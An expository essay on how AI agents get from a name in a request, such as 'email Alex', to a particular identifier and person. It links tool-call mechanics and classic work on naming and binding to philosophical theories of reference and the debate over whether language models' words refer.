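# How AI agents fix what their words refer to in the outside world

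## What happens between a word in a request and the thing acted on?

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it picks out, which philosophers of language call its referent. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in other software. When an agent is told to write to a colleague, delete a file or install a software package, it has to get from the words of the instruction to one particular colleague, file or package. It can reach any of these only through an identifier, which is a string of characters that some system uses to pick out one object. Email addresses, package names and customer account numbers are all identifiers.

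*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) uses the request "email Alex about the launch" to show that an agent can choose the right tool and still act on the wrong thing. These wrong-target actions happened in about a quarter of the test runs in which the agent had to act without asking.

### Models, agents and tool calls

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce more of it. Its developers do not write the rules it follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts the strength of connections between simple processing units whenever the model makes a mistake, and that the resulting patterns are stored in those connection strengths, or weights. So the model has only tendencies to produce some strings after others, with no internal address book in which to look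 up Alex.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) defines an agent as an entity, powered by a language model, that can plan and take actions towards goals over many iterations. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agent products in use, applies a more practical test, which requires write access to a computer and the ability to choose tools. Write access matters most for reference, because an agent that confuses two people called Alex can send one of them the other's mail, while a chatbot would only give a wrong answer.

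A tool is an operation that a developer describes to the model by giving its name, what it does, and the arguments (the values to fill in) it needs. A tool call is the model's structured request to use one. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary code, run by the developer or the AI company, carries out the operation and sends back the result. The model may then make more requests before it produces a final answer.

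Nearly everything the model handles in this loop is a string. *Function calling*, by OpenAI, explains that tool definitions go into the system message, the text that precedes the conversation, and that the result of a call should typically be a string. Some tools return images, but a photograph of Alex, like an email address, only represents Alex. Developers can switch on a strict mode, which forces every call to match the tool's declared form. This catches errors such as a missing field or a number where the tool requires text, but it can't catch the wrong Alex, because both Alexes' addresses have the same form.

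### From "Alex" to a reader

Suppose the agent has one tool that searches a contact list and another that sends email. The email tool takes two arguments, the recipient's address and the message body.

The process starts with a word in the request, such as "Alex", which Suresh Babu and Indukuri call a mention. "The launch" is a second mention and needs its own referent, perhaps a project or a document. The user presumably has one person in mind, but the model has only the name and the text before it. The agent can already get the wrong person at this stage, because the user may mean an Alex who appears in none of the systems it can search.

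Next the model outputs a search call with "Alex" as the query, and the tool returns some records. Suresh Babu and Indukuri define the candidate set as every entity that remains plausible given the instruction and the current state of the systems around the agent. A mention is ambiguous when that set has more than one member. Suppose it contains Alex Chen on the launch team and Alex Kumar in customer success. The set depends heavily on where the tool searches. Contacts, recent email threads, calendar invitations and a company directory may each hold different people called Alex, and if the search misses the right one, no choice among the results will be correct.

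The agent then picks a record. The words "about the launch" make Chen the better match. But the user may want Kumar to hear about the launch precisely because Kumar is not on the launch team and has customers who will ask about it. The model chooses by how well the text of each record fits the request, so it can choose the wrong person. The agent could instead ask the user which of the two to write to.

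After settling on Chen, the model writes Chen's address into the tool call, generating it bit by bit like any other text. The address usually matches the record exactly, but the target can also change at this step if the model alters a character or carries over an address from earlier in the conversation. The mail system then delivers to the address it receives, regardless of whom the user meant by "Alex".

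Delivery takes two more lookups. *A note on Inter-Network Naming, Addressing, and Routing* (Shoch, 1978) describes the arrangement for mail on the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet, and email still follows the same outline. In an address of the form "User@Host", the host part leads to a mail server, which interprets the user part. Different people control the two lookups. If Chen's company lets its domain name lapse and a stranger buys it, the host part leads to the stranger's server. If Chen leaves and an administrator gives the same mailbox name to a new employee, the host part still leads to the same server, but the user part now leads to the new employee. Both cases are rebindings, in which the address in the contact list stays the same but the object it leads to changes.

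The final step is from the mailbox to the person. Shoch observed that telephone callers intend their signals for a person but always send them to an instrument, and a mailbox is an instrument in this sense. An assistant may read Alex Chen's mail, a forwarding rule may copy it elsewhere, or a thief may have the password. Who reads the message therefore depends on facts about an office rather than on any entry in a table.

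A lookup chain is the series of steps from the words of a request to the object acted on, provided that someone could trace each step afterwards. Not every tool call has a lookup chain, because the agent may have got the address without looking it up.

### Three sources of an identifier

An agent can get an identifier from the user, from a tool's output, or from the model, which may produce one from what it learned in training. The record of where an identifier came from is its provenance. A test prompt in *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark of agents whose tools are unreliable, restricts the model to evidence in the user's request or earlier tool results and forbids it to invent missing identifiers, file paths, dates or amounts.

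An address that the user typed is the simplest case, though the user may have mistyped it or copied it from an old signature. An address that a tool returned is only as reliable as the record it came from, which someone else may have written. That record could be a contact list or an incoming email that asks for replies at a new address. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* explains that the company trains its Claude models to treat instructions inside tool results as potentially untrusted third-party content. A bare address is data, not an instruction, so this training may not cover it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, says more generally that a legitimate tool can become unsafe when its arguments come from untrusted or wrongly generated values.

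The third source is the model's own guess. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives a harmless example in which a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, and the model may fill in New York. According to the same page, Opus models are much more likely to notice the gap and ask, while Sonnet models may infer a value. Email addresses are easier to guess, because so many organisations build them from a first name, a surname and a domain. A model that has the person's name and company can construct an address without searching for it. The guess may be correct, in which case it is identical to the address a lookup would have returned, and nobody could tell from the address alone which method the model had used.

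Work on training data makes the same distinction. *SAP* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for generating practice conversations in which every argument of every tool call must have a declared source. The source may be the starting state of the environment, the output of an earlier call, an earlier message from the user, or a new value that the user supplies in the current turn. The assistant cannot read the starting state directly, so every value reaches it through the user or a tool. None of the four labels would fit an address that the model made up. Tian and colleagues argue that models trained without enough such dependencies fabricate references, reuse stale values from the user, or make up substitutes when an earlier call fails.

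They also measure how far a value travels before use. If it enters the conversation in one turn and the agent uses it in a later one, then

chain length = turn of use − turn of entry.

If a search returns an address in the first turn and the agent uses it in the third, the chain length is two. Tian and colleagues use chain length to compare sets of training data, but it also matters for reference, because the longer an agent holds an address, the more time someone has to rebind it to something else. A correct record of where the address came from would not reveal the change.

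Developers can also keep an identifier out of the model's output. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. For example, if the user has picked an order from a menu, the code should supply the order number, and the refund tool should have no argument for it. The model then can't guess the wrong order, but this doesn't help when the user gives only a name, such as "Alex", that still needs interpreting.

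### Names, addresses and routes

Computer scientists worked out a vocabulary for these links decades before language models. *Naming and Binding of Objects* (Saltzer, 1978) defines binding as choosing a mapping from a name to a particular object. A binding is the resulting link, such as the entry that ties Chen's contact record to an address. A context is a set of bindings, and resolving a name means using it to locate an object in a context. A resolver is a system that takes an identifier and returns whatever object the identifier is bound to at that moment. The contact list is a resolver, and so is the domain name system, which turns the host part of an email address into the location of a server.

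A namespace is the collection of names that make sense within one context. The same name can refer to different objects in two namespaces, as "alex" might in a company directory and in a chat program. Saltzer held that a name is always interpreted relative to some context, and he listed a system silently supplying the wrong context as a common problem. Agents add a new way for this to happen, because the model chooses which tool to search with and therefore which namespace "Alex" is looked up in. Saltzer also listed the unstable binding, where the object a name refers to changes unpredictably between when someone writes the name down and when a program uses it.

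The best-known distinction in this field is between names, addresses and routes. The definitions are Shoch's, though writers often credit Saltzer, as *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026) does. A name indicates what we seek, an address where it is, and a route how to get there. In *On the Naming and Binding of Network Destinations*, Saltzer (1982) kept these definitions and added that an object's address is itself a name for the thing the object is bound to. For example, Chen's email address shows the agent where to find Chen by naming a mailbox, which in turn has a location on some server. The route is the path the message takes through the network, which can differ between messages without affecting who receives them.

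Using one string as both name and address causes problems when things move. Saltzer noted that "RADC-Multics" on the Arpanet looked like the name of a computer but named the network port it was plugged into. If the computer moved to another port, either users had to learn a new name or every other machine had to change its tables. Rodriguez finds the same fault in the identifiers of AI agents. If a company runs an invoice-approving agent at a web address and then moves to another cloud provider, every workflow that referred to the agent by that address breaks. These failures are visible, but when a different object takes over the same address, everything still appears to work.

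Saltzer gave another example that applies to Alex. Suppose a network table records that the Lockheed DIALOG Service, an information service of the time, runs on machine 5. This involves three bindings, but the table holds only the one between the service and the machine, which an administrator can change by editing the entry. The table does not record the other two, which make "Lockheed DIALOG Service" the name of that service and "5" the name of that machine. To rename the service, one would have to change people's programs, documentation and scribbled notes, as well as the advertising copy.

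The contact list is a table of this kind. It links a record labelled "Alex Chen" to an address, and anyone with the right permissions can edit that link. The table doesn't contain the link between the user's word "Alex" and one living person. Every resolver in the chain can therefore work as designed, and someone can read the message, without settling what makes that person the right Alex, which the success of the request depends on. According to descriptivism, a name refers to whatever fits the description its user associates with it, so the right Alex is the person who fits what the user has in mind. According to the rival causal theory of names, the user's use of the name traces back to an act of naming, and the right Alex is the person named in that act, whether or not the user's description fits.

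## Does a name refer through a description or through its history?

Someone who knows English can understand "the author of *Waverley*" on first hearing it. But as Russell explained in his lectures on logical atomism, they could know the meaning of every word in the language except "Scott" and still not know who Scott was. The rules of English therefore don't connect the name with the novelist, and philosophers have long disagreed about what does.

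In the nineteenth century John Stuart Mill held that a name stands for its bearer and has no meaning beyond that. His example was Dartmouth, an English town at the mouth of the River Dart. If the river changed course, people could still call the town Dartmouth without contradicting themselves. In *Naming and Necessity*, three lectures given at Princeton in 1970, Kripke sided with Mill on many points but admitted that Mill's view does not explain how a speaker's use of a name comes to pick out one thing. A speaker can point at a town while naming it, but pointing can't explain how people now refer to Walter Scott, who is long dead.

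Descriptivism fills the gap with what the speaker knows. If you ask people who Napoleon was, most will answer with facts, for example that he was emperor of the French and lost at Waterloo. The logicians Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell concluded that facts like these settle whom a speaker is talking about. In the classical version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) sets it out, a speaker refers to x by the name N only if

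the speaker thinks of N as the one and only F, and x is in fact the one and only F.

If the speaker's description is too vague to single anything out, the speaker has not referred to anything.

### What the descriptions were meant to explain

Frege and Russell also wanted to explain how a statement that two names refer to the same thing can be informative. People once called a bright body in the evening sky Hesperus and one in the morning sky Phosphorus, and both turned out to be Venus. If a name contributed only its bearer to a sentence, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would mean that Venus is Venus, which anybody could know without looking at the sky. In *Sense and Reference* (1892), Frege gave each name a sense as well as a referent. The sense of "Hesperus" might be "the body that appears over there in the evening", and the sense of "Phosphorus" might be "the body that appears over there in the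 morning". Astronomers could then discover that one planet fits both descriptions.

Names without bearers are another difficulty. "Santa Claus lives at the North Pole" means something, though there is no Santa Claus for it to be about. Russell, in *On Denoting* (1905), argued that a phrase such as "a man" has no meaning by itself, and that one has to analyse the whole sentence it occurs in. He treated phrases beginning with "the" in the same way, and he held that ordinary names are abbreviations of such phrases. Suppose that "Aristotle" abbreviates "the last great philosopher of antiquity". Then "Aristotle was fond of dogs" becomes

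exactly one person was last among the great philosophers of antiquity, and any such person was fond of dogs.

If a name is short for a description, a sentence about Aristotle can be restated without naming him, so it has a meaning whether or not he existed. "Aristotle never existed" then means that nobody fits the description. Without some analysis of this kind, a speaker would apparently have to refer to Aristotle in order to deny that he existed.

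### From one description to a cluster

The analysis needs a particular description for each name, but speakers can associate different descriptions with the same name. In a footnote, Frege imagined one person for whom "Aristotle" has the sense "the pupil of Plato and teacher of Alexander the Great", and another for whom it has the sense "the teacher of Alexander the Great who was born in Stagira". The sentence "Aristotle was born in Stagira" is informative to the first person but true by definition for the second. Frege thought such differences were tolerable in ordinary language as long as both people referred to the same man.

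Later philosophers replaced the single description with a collection. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked how much of the Bible's account of Moses would have to be false before he gave up a statement about Moses, and suggested that nobody has decided this in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Names* quotes a passage in which P. F. Strawson imagined asking every member of a group to write down the main facts about Socrates. The most common answers form a composite description, and the name refers to the one person who fits a reasonable proportion of it. Strawson thought that if half the facts were true of one man and half of another, there would be no such person as Socrates, and statements about Socrates would be neither true nor false.

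John Searle usually gets the credit for this cluster theory because of a 1958 article. Zvolenszky, in *Searle on Analyticity, Necessity, and Proper Names*, argues that Searle's actual view was crucially different. But the cluster theory was the one Kripke set out to refute, and he stated it more precisely than its supporters had.

In Kripke's version of the cluster theory, the name "X" refers to whoever uniquely has most of the properties the speaker believes X has, where some properties may count more than others. If no single individual does, the name refers to nothing. The theory also holds that the speaker knows, without investigating, that if X exists then X has most of these properties. A stronger form makes the cluster of properties the meaning of the name, so that X could not exist and lack most of them. Kripke added the condition that the properties must not presuppose an answer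 to whom the name refers to.

### Kripke's objections

His modal argument, which concerns what could have been otherwise, targets the stronger form. Aristotle might never have gone into philosophy or teaching. He would still have been Aristotle, though he would have done none of the things people remember him for. If "Aristotle" meant "the teacher of Alexander", then supposing that Aristotle never taught would mean supposing that Alexander's teacher never taught Alexander. Searle had noticed this problem with single descriptions and suggested that Aristotle must have had at least one of the properties people commonly attribute to him, but need not have had any particular one. Kripke replied that Aristotle could have lacked them all, just as Hitler could have spent his whole life quietly in Linz.

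Kripke explained this by arguing that names are rigid designators, which stand for the same thing whenever we use them to describe how the world might have been. "The teacher of Alexander" is not rigid, because someone else might have taught him.

Some descriptivists answered that a description can behave in the same way if it picks out its object before the "might" applies. "The man who taught Alexander might not have taught him" is true if it is about the man who in fact did. Kripke thought that this could not account for all the evidence, because the difference appears even in sentences without "might". Suppose somebody else had been the last great philosopher of antiquity. On Russell's analysis, whether "Aristotle was fond of dogs" correctly describes that history depends on whether that other person liked dogs, which seems irrelevant. Descriptivists can respond by building the actual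 world into the description, as in "the person who actually taught Alexander", but they then have to show that ordinary names have such a meaning.

Descriptivists can reply more modestly by giving up the claim that a name means the same as a description. Kripke himself supplied the model for this reply with his example of the standard metre. Someone might introduce "one metre" as the length of a certain stick at a certain time. The stick could have been longer at that time if someone had heated it, so "one metre" does not mean "the length of that stick". The description only fixes which length the term stands for. Likewise, a description might fix the referent of "Aristotle" without being what the name means. Soames, a philosopher of language, calls this weak descriptivism and notes that the modal argument does not defeat it. But if the description is no longer part of the meaning, descriptivists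 lose their explanations of "Hesperus is Phosphorus" and of Santa Claus.

Kripke's other arguments also apply to weak descriptivism, since they concern whom people actually refer to. One is the argument from ignorance. Most people who have heard of Cicero know that he was a famous Roman orator, but do not suppose that he was the only one. Many people who use Richard Feynman's name could say only that he was "a physicist or something", and could not say how he differed from Murray Gell-Mann, another leading physicist of the time. Descriptivism implies that these people refer to nobody, or to no physicist in particular. Yet someone who has only overheard the name can ask "Who is Feynman?" and be asking about Feynman.

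The argument from error uses a story about the logician Kurt Gödel. Many people know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which says roughly that no consistent set of axioms a computer could list will settle every question about whole numbers. Kripke asked his audience to imagine that a man called Schmidt did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript after Schmidt died and received the credit. Schmidt would then be the only person who fits the description "the man who discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic". According to descriptivism, people who know nothing else about Gödel would have been talking about Schmidt whenever they used Gödel's name. Kripke thought it obvious that they would have been talking about Gödel and had a false belief about him.

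This depends on sharing Kripke's judgement about an invented case. He expected some listeners to find that case too odd to matter, so he added a real one. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the Peano axioms for the natural numbers, but Kripke had been told that Richard Dedekind discovered them first, and that Peano credited him in a footnote that later readers ignored. It would be strange to conclude that people who say "Peano" mean Dedekind. For some other names, the usual descriptions may fit nobody. Kripke reported that Biblical scholars generally held that Jonah was a real prophet, although they doubted nearly everything in the story about him, including the journey to Nineveh and the fish.

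The description theory is wrong to treat even an accurate description as part of a name's meaning. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, historians discover that the man on whom Plato based the character of Socrates died before Plato was born. People would then conclude that Socrates did not teach Plato. So a speaker who correctly believes that he did has learned a fact about him, and could in principle have to give up that belief. By contrast, no discovery could show that bachelors are married, because being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means.

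A descriptivist might look for a safer description, such as "the man to whom people commonly attribute the incompleteness theorem", which is true of Gödel even if Schmidt proved the theorem. Kripke objects that this is circular. Saying "Gödel proved it" attributes the theorem to Gödel only if people already use the name to refer to him. If everyone used "Gödel" for the man to whom people attribute the theorem, nobody's use would have a referent. Identifying Einstein as the discoverer of relativity is also circular if the speaker can only describe relativity as Einstein's theory. The simplest case is the proposal, which Kripke attributes to the philosopher William Kneale, that "Socrates" means "the individual called 'Socrates'". If this means the individual whom the speaker calls Socrates, it amounts to the claim that the speaker refers to whomever the speaker refers to.

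Kripke accepted that a description sometimes fixes what a name refers to. The London police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed a certain series of murders. If the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier named Neptune before anyone had seen it, he must have used the name for whichever planet was disturbing the orbits of certain others. People could also decide privately to use "Gödel" for whoever proved the theorem, and they would then refer to Schmidt if the story were true. But few people use names that way.

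### Donnellan and Putnam

Other philosophers had reached similar conclusions independently. In 1969 Peter Geach traced names back through a chain of speakers, and in 1970 Keith Donnellan published *Proper Names and Identifying Descriptions*. Donnellan's best-known example is Thales, whom people know mainly as the ancient Greek who held that all is water. Suppose the reports about Thales trace back to a well-digger who only wished aloud that everything were water so that he could stop digging, and that a hermit nobody ever heard about really did hold the doctrine. The description fits the hermit, but he played no part in how anyone came to use the name "Thales", so it is hard to see how anybody could have been talking about him.

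Hilary Putnam extended the argument from names to words for kinds of things in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, which he abbreviated as XYZ. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, an inhabitant of Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and experiences connected with the word "water" and given the same description of it. Putnam held that they still referred to different liquids, one to H2O and the other to XYZ, because those were the liquids each community had been in contact with.

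Putnam also admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart and he used the word as they did. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Strawson had similarly allowed that, for names, the speakers who know most can supply the descriptions for everyone else. This would cover the Feynman case, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it weakens one attraction of descriptivism. We normally expect a speaker who uses a name to be able to answer "Which one do you mean?", but a speaker who leaves the description to experts may not be able to.

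Twin Earth is less of a problem for a descriptivist who lets the description mention the speaker's surroundings. "The clear liquid in the rivers around here" picks out H2O when someone on Earth uses it and XYZ when someone on Twin Earth does. The referent then depends on the speaker's location as well as the speaker's thoughts, but a description still helps determine it.

### The causal picture

Kripke proposed that what a name refers to depends on how the name reached the speaker. Parents name their baby and talk about the child to their friends, other people meet the child, and the name spreads from one speaker to the next. Someone at the far end of such a chain, who has heard of Feynman "in the market place or elsewhere", refers to Feynman because the chain leads back to him. This holds even if the speaker can't identify Feynman or remember who first mentioned him.

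The chain starts with a naming act, which Kripke called a baptism. The namer may point at the object or fix the reference by a description, as with Neptune. After that, each person who picks up the name relies on the person who passed it on.

A name keeps its reference as it passes between speakers only if each person who learns it intends to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. In Kripke's example, if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, his use of it for the animal would not refer to the emperor, even though the emperor is part of its causal history. Kripke suggested that a failure to keep the reference fixed might also explain why "Santa Claus" probably no longer refers to the saint from whose name it may have come. The speaker doesn't need any particular belief about what the name's bearer is like. Someone who believes only false things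 about Gödel can still intend to use "Gödel" as other people do.

Kripke was careful not to call this a theory. He said he wanted to offer "a better picture than the picture presented by the received views", and he gave a case in which the conditions he had listed might not be enough. A teacher tells a class that George Smith was the first person to square the circle. George Smith is the teacher's neighbour, and his name was simply the first that came to mind. A causal chain runs from the pupils' use of the name back to the neighbour, yet it isn't clear that they have a false belief about him. They probably would have a false belief about Newton if the teacher had told them something false about him. Kripke was not sure what made the difference.

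The picture also leaves reference partly unexplained. It relies on speakers intending to use a name with the same reference as someone else, so someone who lacked the concept of reference could not learn it from this picture. Kripke accepted this. He doubted that anyone would find an analysis of reference in completely different terms, and he thought that any exact conditions for reference would be very complicated.

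Later causal theorists tried to supply some of the missing detail. Names sometimes change their reference, even though the original naming act can't be altered. Gareth Evans made this point in 1973 with the name "Madagascar". Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, emphasised that the naming act is usually only the first of many occasions on which people perceive the bearer and use the name for it. Each occasion grounds the name in its bearer again. If speakers begin to ground the name in a different object, the balance of groundings can shift over time, so the theory can allow for a change of reference. But it then no longer traces every name to a single event, and it needs an account of how many new groundings are enough.

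### Speaker's reference and semantic reference

People sometimes refer to one thing with the name of another. In an example from *Naming and Necessity*, two men see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?", and the other replies, "Raking the leaves." Kripke granted that in some sense the two men are referring to Smith, but said that they are still using "Jones" as a name of Jones. A name's semantic referent is the thing it names, while the speaker's referent is the thing the speaker is talking about on a particular occasion. False beliefs can make the two differ.

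Kripke introduced the distinction in response to Donnellan's earlier work on descriptions. Someone at a party says, "The man over there with the champagne in his glass is happy." The man the speaker means has water in his glass, and another man in the room may have champagne. Donnellan held that the speaker can use the description to refer to the man with the water. Kripke agreed that the speaker may refer to him, but doubted that this had much to do with what the words mean. In his view, the description's semantic referent is whoever uniquely fits it.

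How people correct such mistakes is some evidence for Kripke's view. If the two men learned that they had been watching Smith, they would take back the statement that Jones was raking the leaves, rather than insist that "Jones" had been a name for Smith during the conversation. The distinction also helps Kripke with the Gödel case. Someone who says "Gödel used a clever trick in this step of the proof" may be interested mainly in whoever wrote the proof. That person might then be referring to Schmidt in the speaker's sense, though "Gödel" is still a name of Gödel.

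When two people share a name, a listener also has to work out which of them a speaker means. Suppose two friends know one Boris who has never held office and another who was prime minister of the United Kingdom. When one friend says "Boris likes to party", the other may ask which Boris, and the answer "the former prime minister" seems to settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as a reason to find descriptivism attractive, and notes that views without such descriptions have more trouble with shared names. Kripke preferred to speak of different people's names as different names that sound alike, each with its own history. This gives every name a single bearer, but listeners still have to work out which name they have heard.

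Descriptions can help listeners tell which bearer of a name a speaker means without fixing what the name refers to. "The Roman author" is enough to show that a speaker means Cicero the man and not the town in Illinois, but it doesn't single him out among Roman authors, who included his brother Quintus. Even a false description can distinguish two bearers of a name, since a listener who wrongly believes that Columbus was the first European to reach the Americas will still know which Columbus a speaker means. The success of such descriptions in conversation is therefore weak evidence that they determine what the name refers to.

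### The chain as a description

Descriptivists could also reply by putting the name's history into the description. Strawson had come close to this in a footnote, where he said that one speaker's reference may borrow its credentials from another's. A speaker might mean by "Gödel" the man Jones calls Gödel, and Jones might in turn rely on someone else. As long as the chain doesn't loop, it can end with a person who identifies Gödel independently.

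Kripke objected that speakers often forget where they learned a name, and sometimes misremember. Suppose someone picked up "Cicero" from Smith, who uses it for the Roman orator, but later believes he got it from Jones. Unknown to him, Jones uses "Cicero" only for a German spy. On Strawson's proposal, the speaker now refers to the spy. Kripke thought the speaker still refers to the orator, because reference depends on how the name actually reached him, whatever he believes about it.

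Causal descriptivism avoids this objection. David Lewis proposed the view in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), and Frederick Kroon defended it in *Causal Descriptivism* (1987). Lewis held that Kripke had refuted only the kind of descriptivism that relied on famous deeds and other peculiarities of the bearer. The speaker can instead associate a name with a description such as

whatever stands at the origin of the use of this name that I acquired.

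The speaker doesn't need to know who or what is at the origin of the name's use, or to remember the people in between. This description fits Feynman for a speaker who knows nothing about physics, and Gödel even if Schmidt proved the theorem. It also restores some of what weak descriptivism had given up. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" becomes the informative claim that two uses of names have the same origin, and "Santa Claus does not exist" can mean that the use of the name has no origin of the right kind. To handle the modal argument, a causal descriptivist can say that the description only fixes the reference, or can add "actual" to it.

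Raatikainen's *Theories of Reference* lists several new kinds of description that philosophers have devised in reply to Kripke, including causal descriptions, descriptions that mention the actual world, and descriptions that mention the name itself. In *Proper names and intentionality* (1982), Searle instead defended descriptivism against the causal theorists by making names part of a general account of how minds and language can be about things.

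Critics say that the description in causal descriptivism is redundant. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny argued that standing in the right causal relation to Feynman is already enough for a speaker to refer to him. A child who has picked up a name from their parents presumably refers to the name's bearer without any thought about the origins of linguistic practices. And a speaker who had the description in mind but no causal chain behind the name would refer to nothing.

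The defence is that speakers know the description tacitly. People who hear the story of Gödel and Schmidt judge that "Gödel" refers to Gödel, and they can judge any number of similar stories. Lewis and others took such judgements to show that speakers already know, in some sense, how a name's history settles its reference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty that this knowledge may be a general theory of reference, which speakers apply to "Gödel" as they would to any other name, and so not part of that name's meaning. People can also judge correctly whether a sentence is grammatical without having a theory of grammar in mind. A linguist who works out the theory from their judgements is giving a scientific account of those judgements rather than reporting what the speakers meant.

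Robert Nozick pointed out to Kripke that descriptivism is trivially true if someone can state the exact conditions under which a name refers to an object without using the notion of reference. The referent would then be the one thing that meets those conditions, and "the thing that meets those conditions" is a description. Kripke replied that he had offered no such conditions and doubted that there were any. If there were, he added, the description would be completely different from the ones that Frege, Russell and Searle had in mind.

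That reply seems right about the older theory. A speaker who refers to Feynman through "whatever stands at the origin of this use" relies on other people and past events, and no amount of information about Feynman himself could replace them. In ordinary cases, then, causal descriptivists and causal theorists agree about which person a name refers to. They disagree about whether the speaker's grasp of the causal relation helps explain the reference, and Raatikainen writes that the length of the debate raises doubt about whether the two sides understand the question in the same way. Both views differ more from classical descriptivism, which gives a different answer about what a name refers to whenever the speaker's information is thin or wrong. An AI agent that guesses an identifier from what its model associates with the target is like the classical descriptivist's speaker, while one that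 looks the identifier up relies on links that other people made, as the causal theory describes.

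## Do a language model's own words refer to anything?

A language model can write "Giuseppe Peano" or the name of a popular software library without looking anything up, because it learned these names from its training text. An agent may write several such names while still planning what to search for. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, give a practical reason to ask whether these names refer. Suppose a model writes a biography of Peano that contains the false sentence "Peano taught in Bologna". If "Peano" refers to nobody there, the sentence isn't about Peano, and readers can call it false only under an interpretation they supply themselves.

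The dispute is mostly about the semantic reference of a model's words. Most of the philosophers involved set aside whether the model itself, as a speaker, is talking about Peano.

### Strings with a history

A model that has learned only from text has never seen or tasted an apple and can't sort apples from oranges. It has only strings, and the order of strings doesn't determine what they stand for. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025) retells a story by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller about a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. Bender and Koller hold that even if the octopus came to use "coconut" exactly as the people do, it wouldn't know what the word means, because it has never been on land and can't connect the word with coconuts.

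Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answer this kind of doubt by comparing two cases. In the first, ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, a friend who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved the theorem. Yet Luke has no experience of Peano and may have read only one line about him, which contained this mistake. His one substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. Luke differs from the ants because he got the word "Peano" from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

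Mandelkern and Linzen reject the premise that a language model's inputs are bare strings. People used those strings to refer to things, and this history fixes what the strings refer to even if the model has no access to it. The argument applies Kripke's causal picture of reference and draws support from Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. Whether a model's "Peano" refers to Peano then depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name leads back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen think the ordinary way models converse counts in favour of membership, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

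One might require members of the community to draw the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". Mandelkern and Linzen reply that connections between words are what a language model is best placed to learn. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the outside world only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", most people would accept him as a speaker and agree that he could refer to Peano. The case suggests that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. It is weaker evidence about models, because readers will assume that Izzy means what he writes because he is human.

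### Does the model have to intend anything?

Kripke required a person who picks up a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. A speaker can be wrong about nearly everything to do with Peano, but still has to mean the name as other people do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) uses this requirement against Mandelkern and Linzen. It argues that models can't plausibly have the right kind of intentions, and that deference to other speakers can't replace those intentions.

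Mandelkern and Linzen consider a demanding and a modest version of the requirement. The demanding version requires speakers to intend a word to stand for whatever fits their beliefs about its bearer. Luke's case rules out this version, because he would then be referring to Gödel. The modest version requires only that speakers intend to follow whatever the word's history in their community determines, which they can do without thinking about reference, as children do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have even this modest intention.

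Koch assumes that models have no mental states and argues that the names they use refer anyway. He distinguishes learning a name from using it later. People mostly use names automatically, so for later uses it is enough that the speaker doesn't intend to depart from earlier use. A model without intentions trivially meets this condition.

Learning a name is a harder case because, as Koch grants, something must connect other people's past use of the name with the learner's future use. In people, the connection is an intention to use the name as others do. That intention is missing in Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. A model can't decide to reassign a name in this way. Its developers built it to use words as they are used in its training texts, and Koch holds that this design secures the same continuity.

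Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), doubts Koch's claim that models use words "in just the same way" as their training texts. Models represent words as lists of numbers derived from statistics, which doesn't appear to be how people learn language. A model that handles only text also can't look at a beach ball and call it red, as a person can. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that he was describing what engineers built models to do, whatever the mechanism. Kripke's picture also never required speakers to be able to perceive what they name.

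That answers Green, but the design still allows some departures from earlier use. For example, a model will call the test server "Napoleon" if a user tells it to. Koch's account can handle this because he allows that a chatbot may pick up a name from a user's message and inherit its reference from the user, for that conversation only. "Napoleon" then has a new chain that starts with the user. Agents depend more on these short chains than on the long ones through training text, because the people named in requests are seldom famous.

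A word can also keep its reference when a machine that intends nothing copies it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that "Shakespeare" refers to the poet in every printed copy of a biography, and would do so even in a photocopy made by accident when a loose page flew into a malfunctioning machine. They call this derivative reference, because it depends on a causal connection to a word that somebody wrote and meant.

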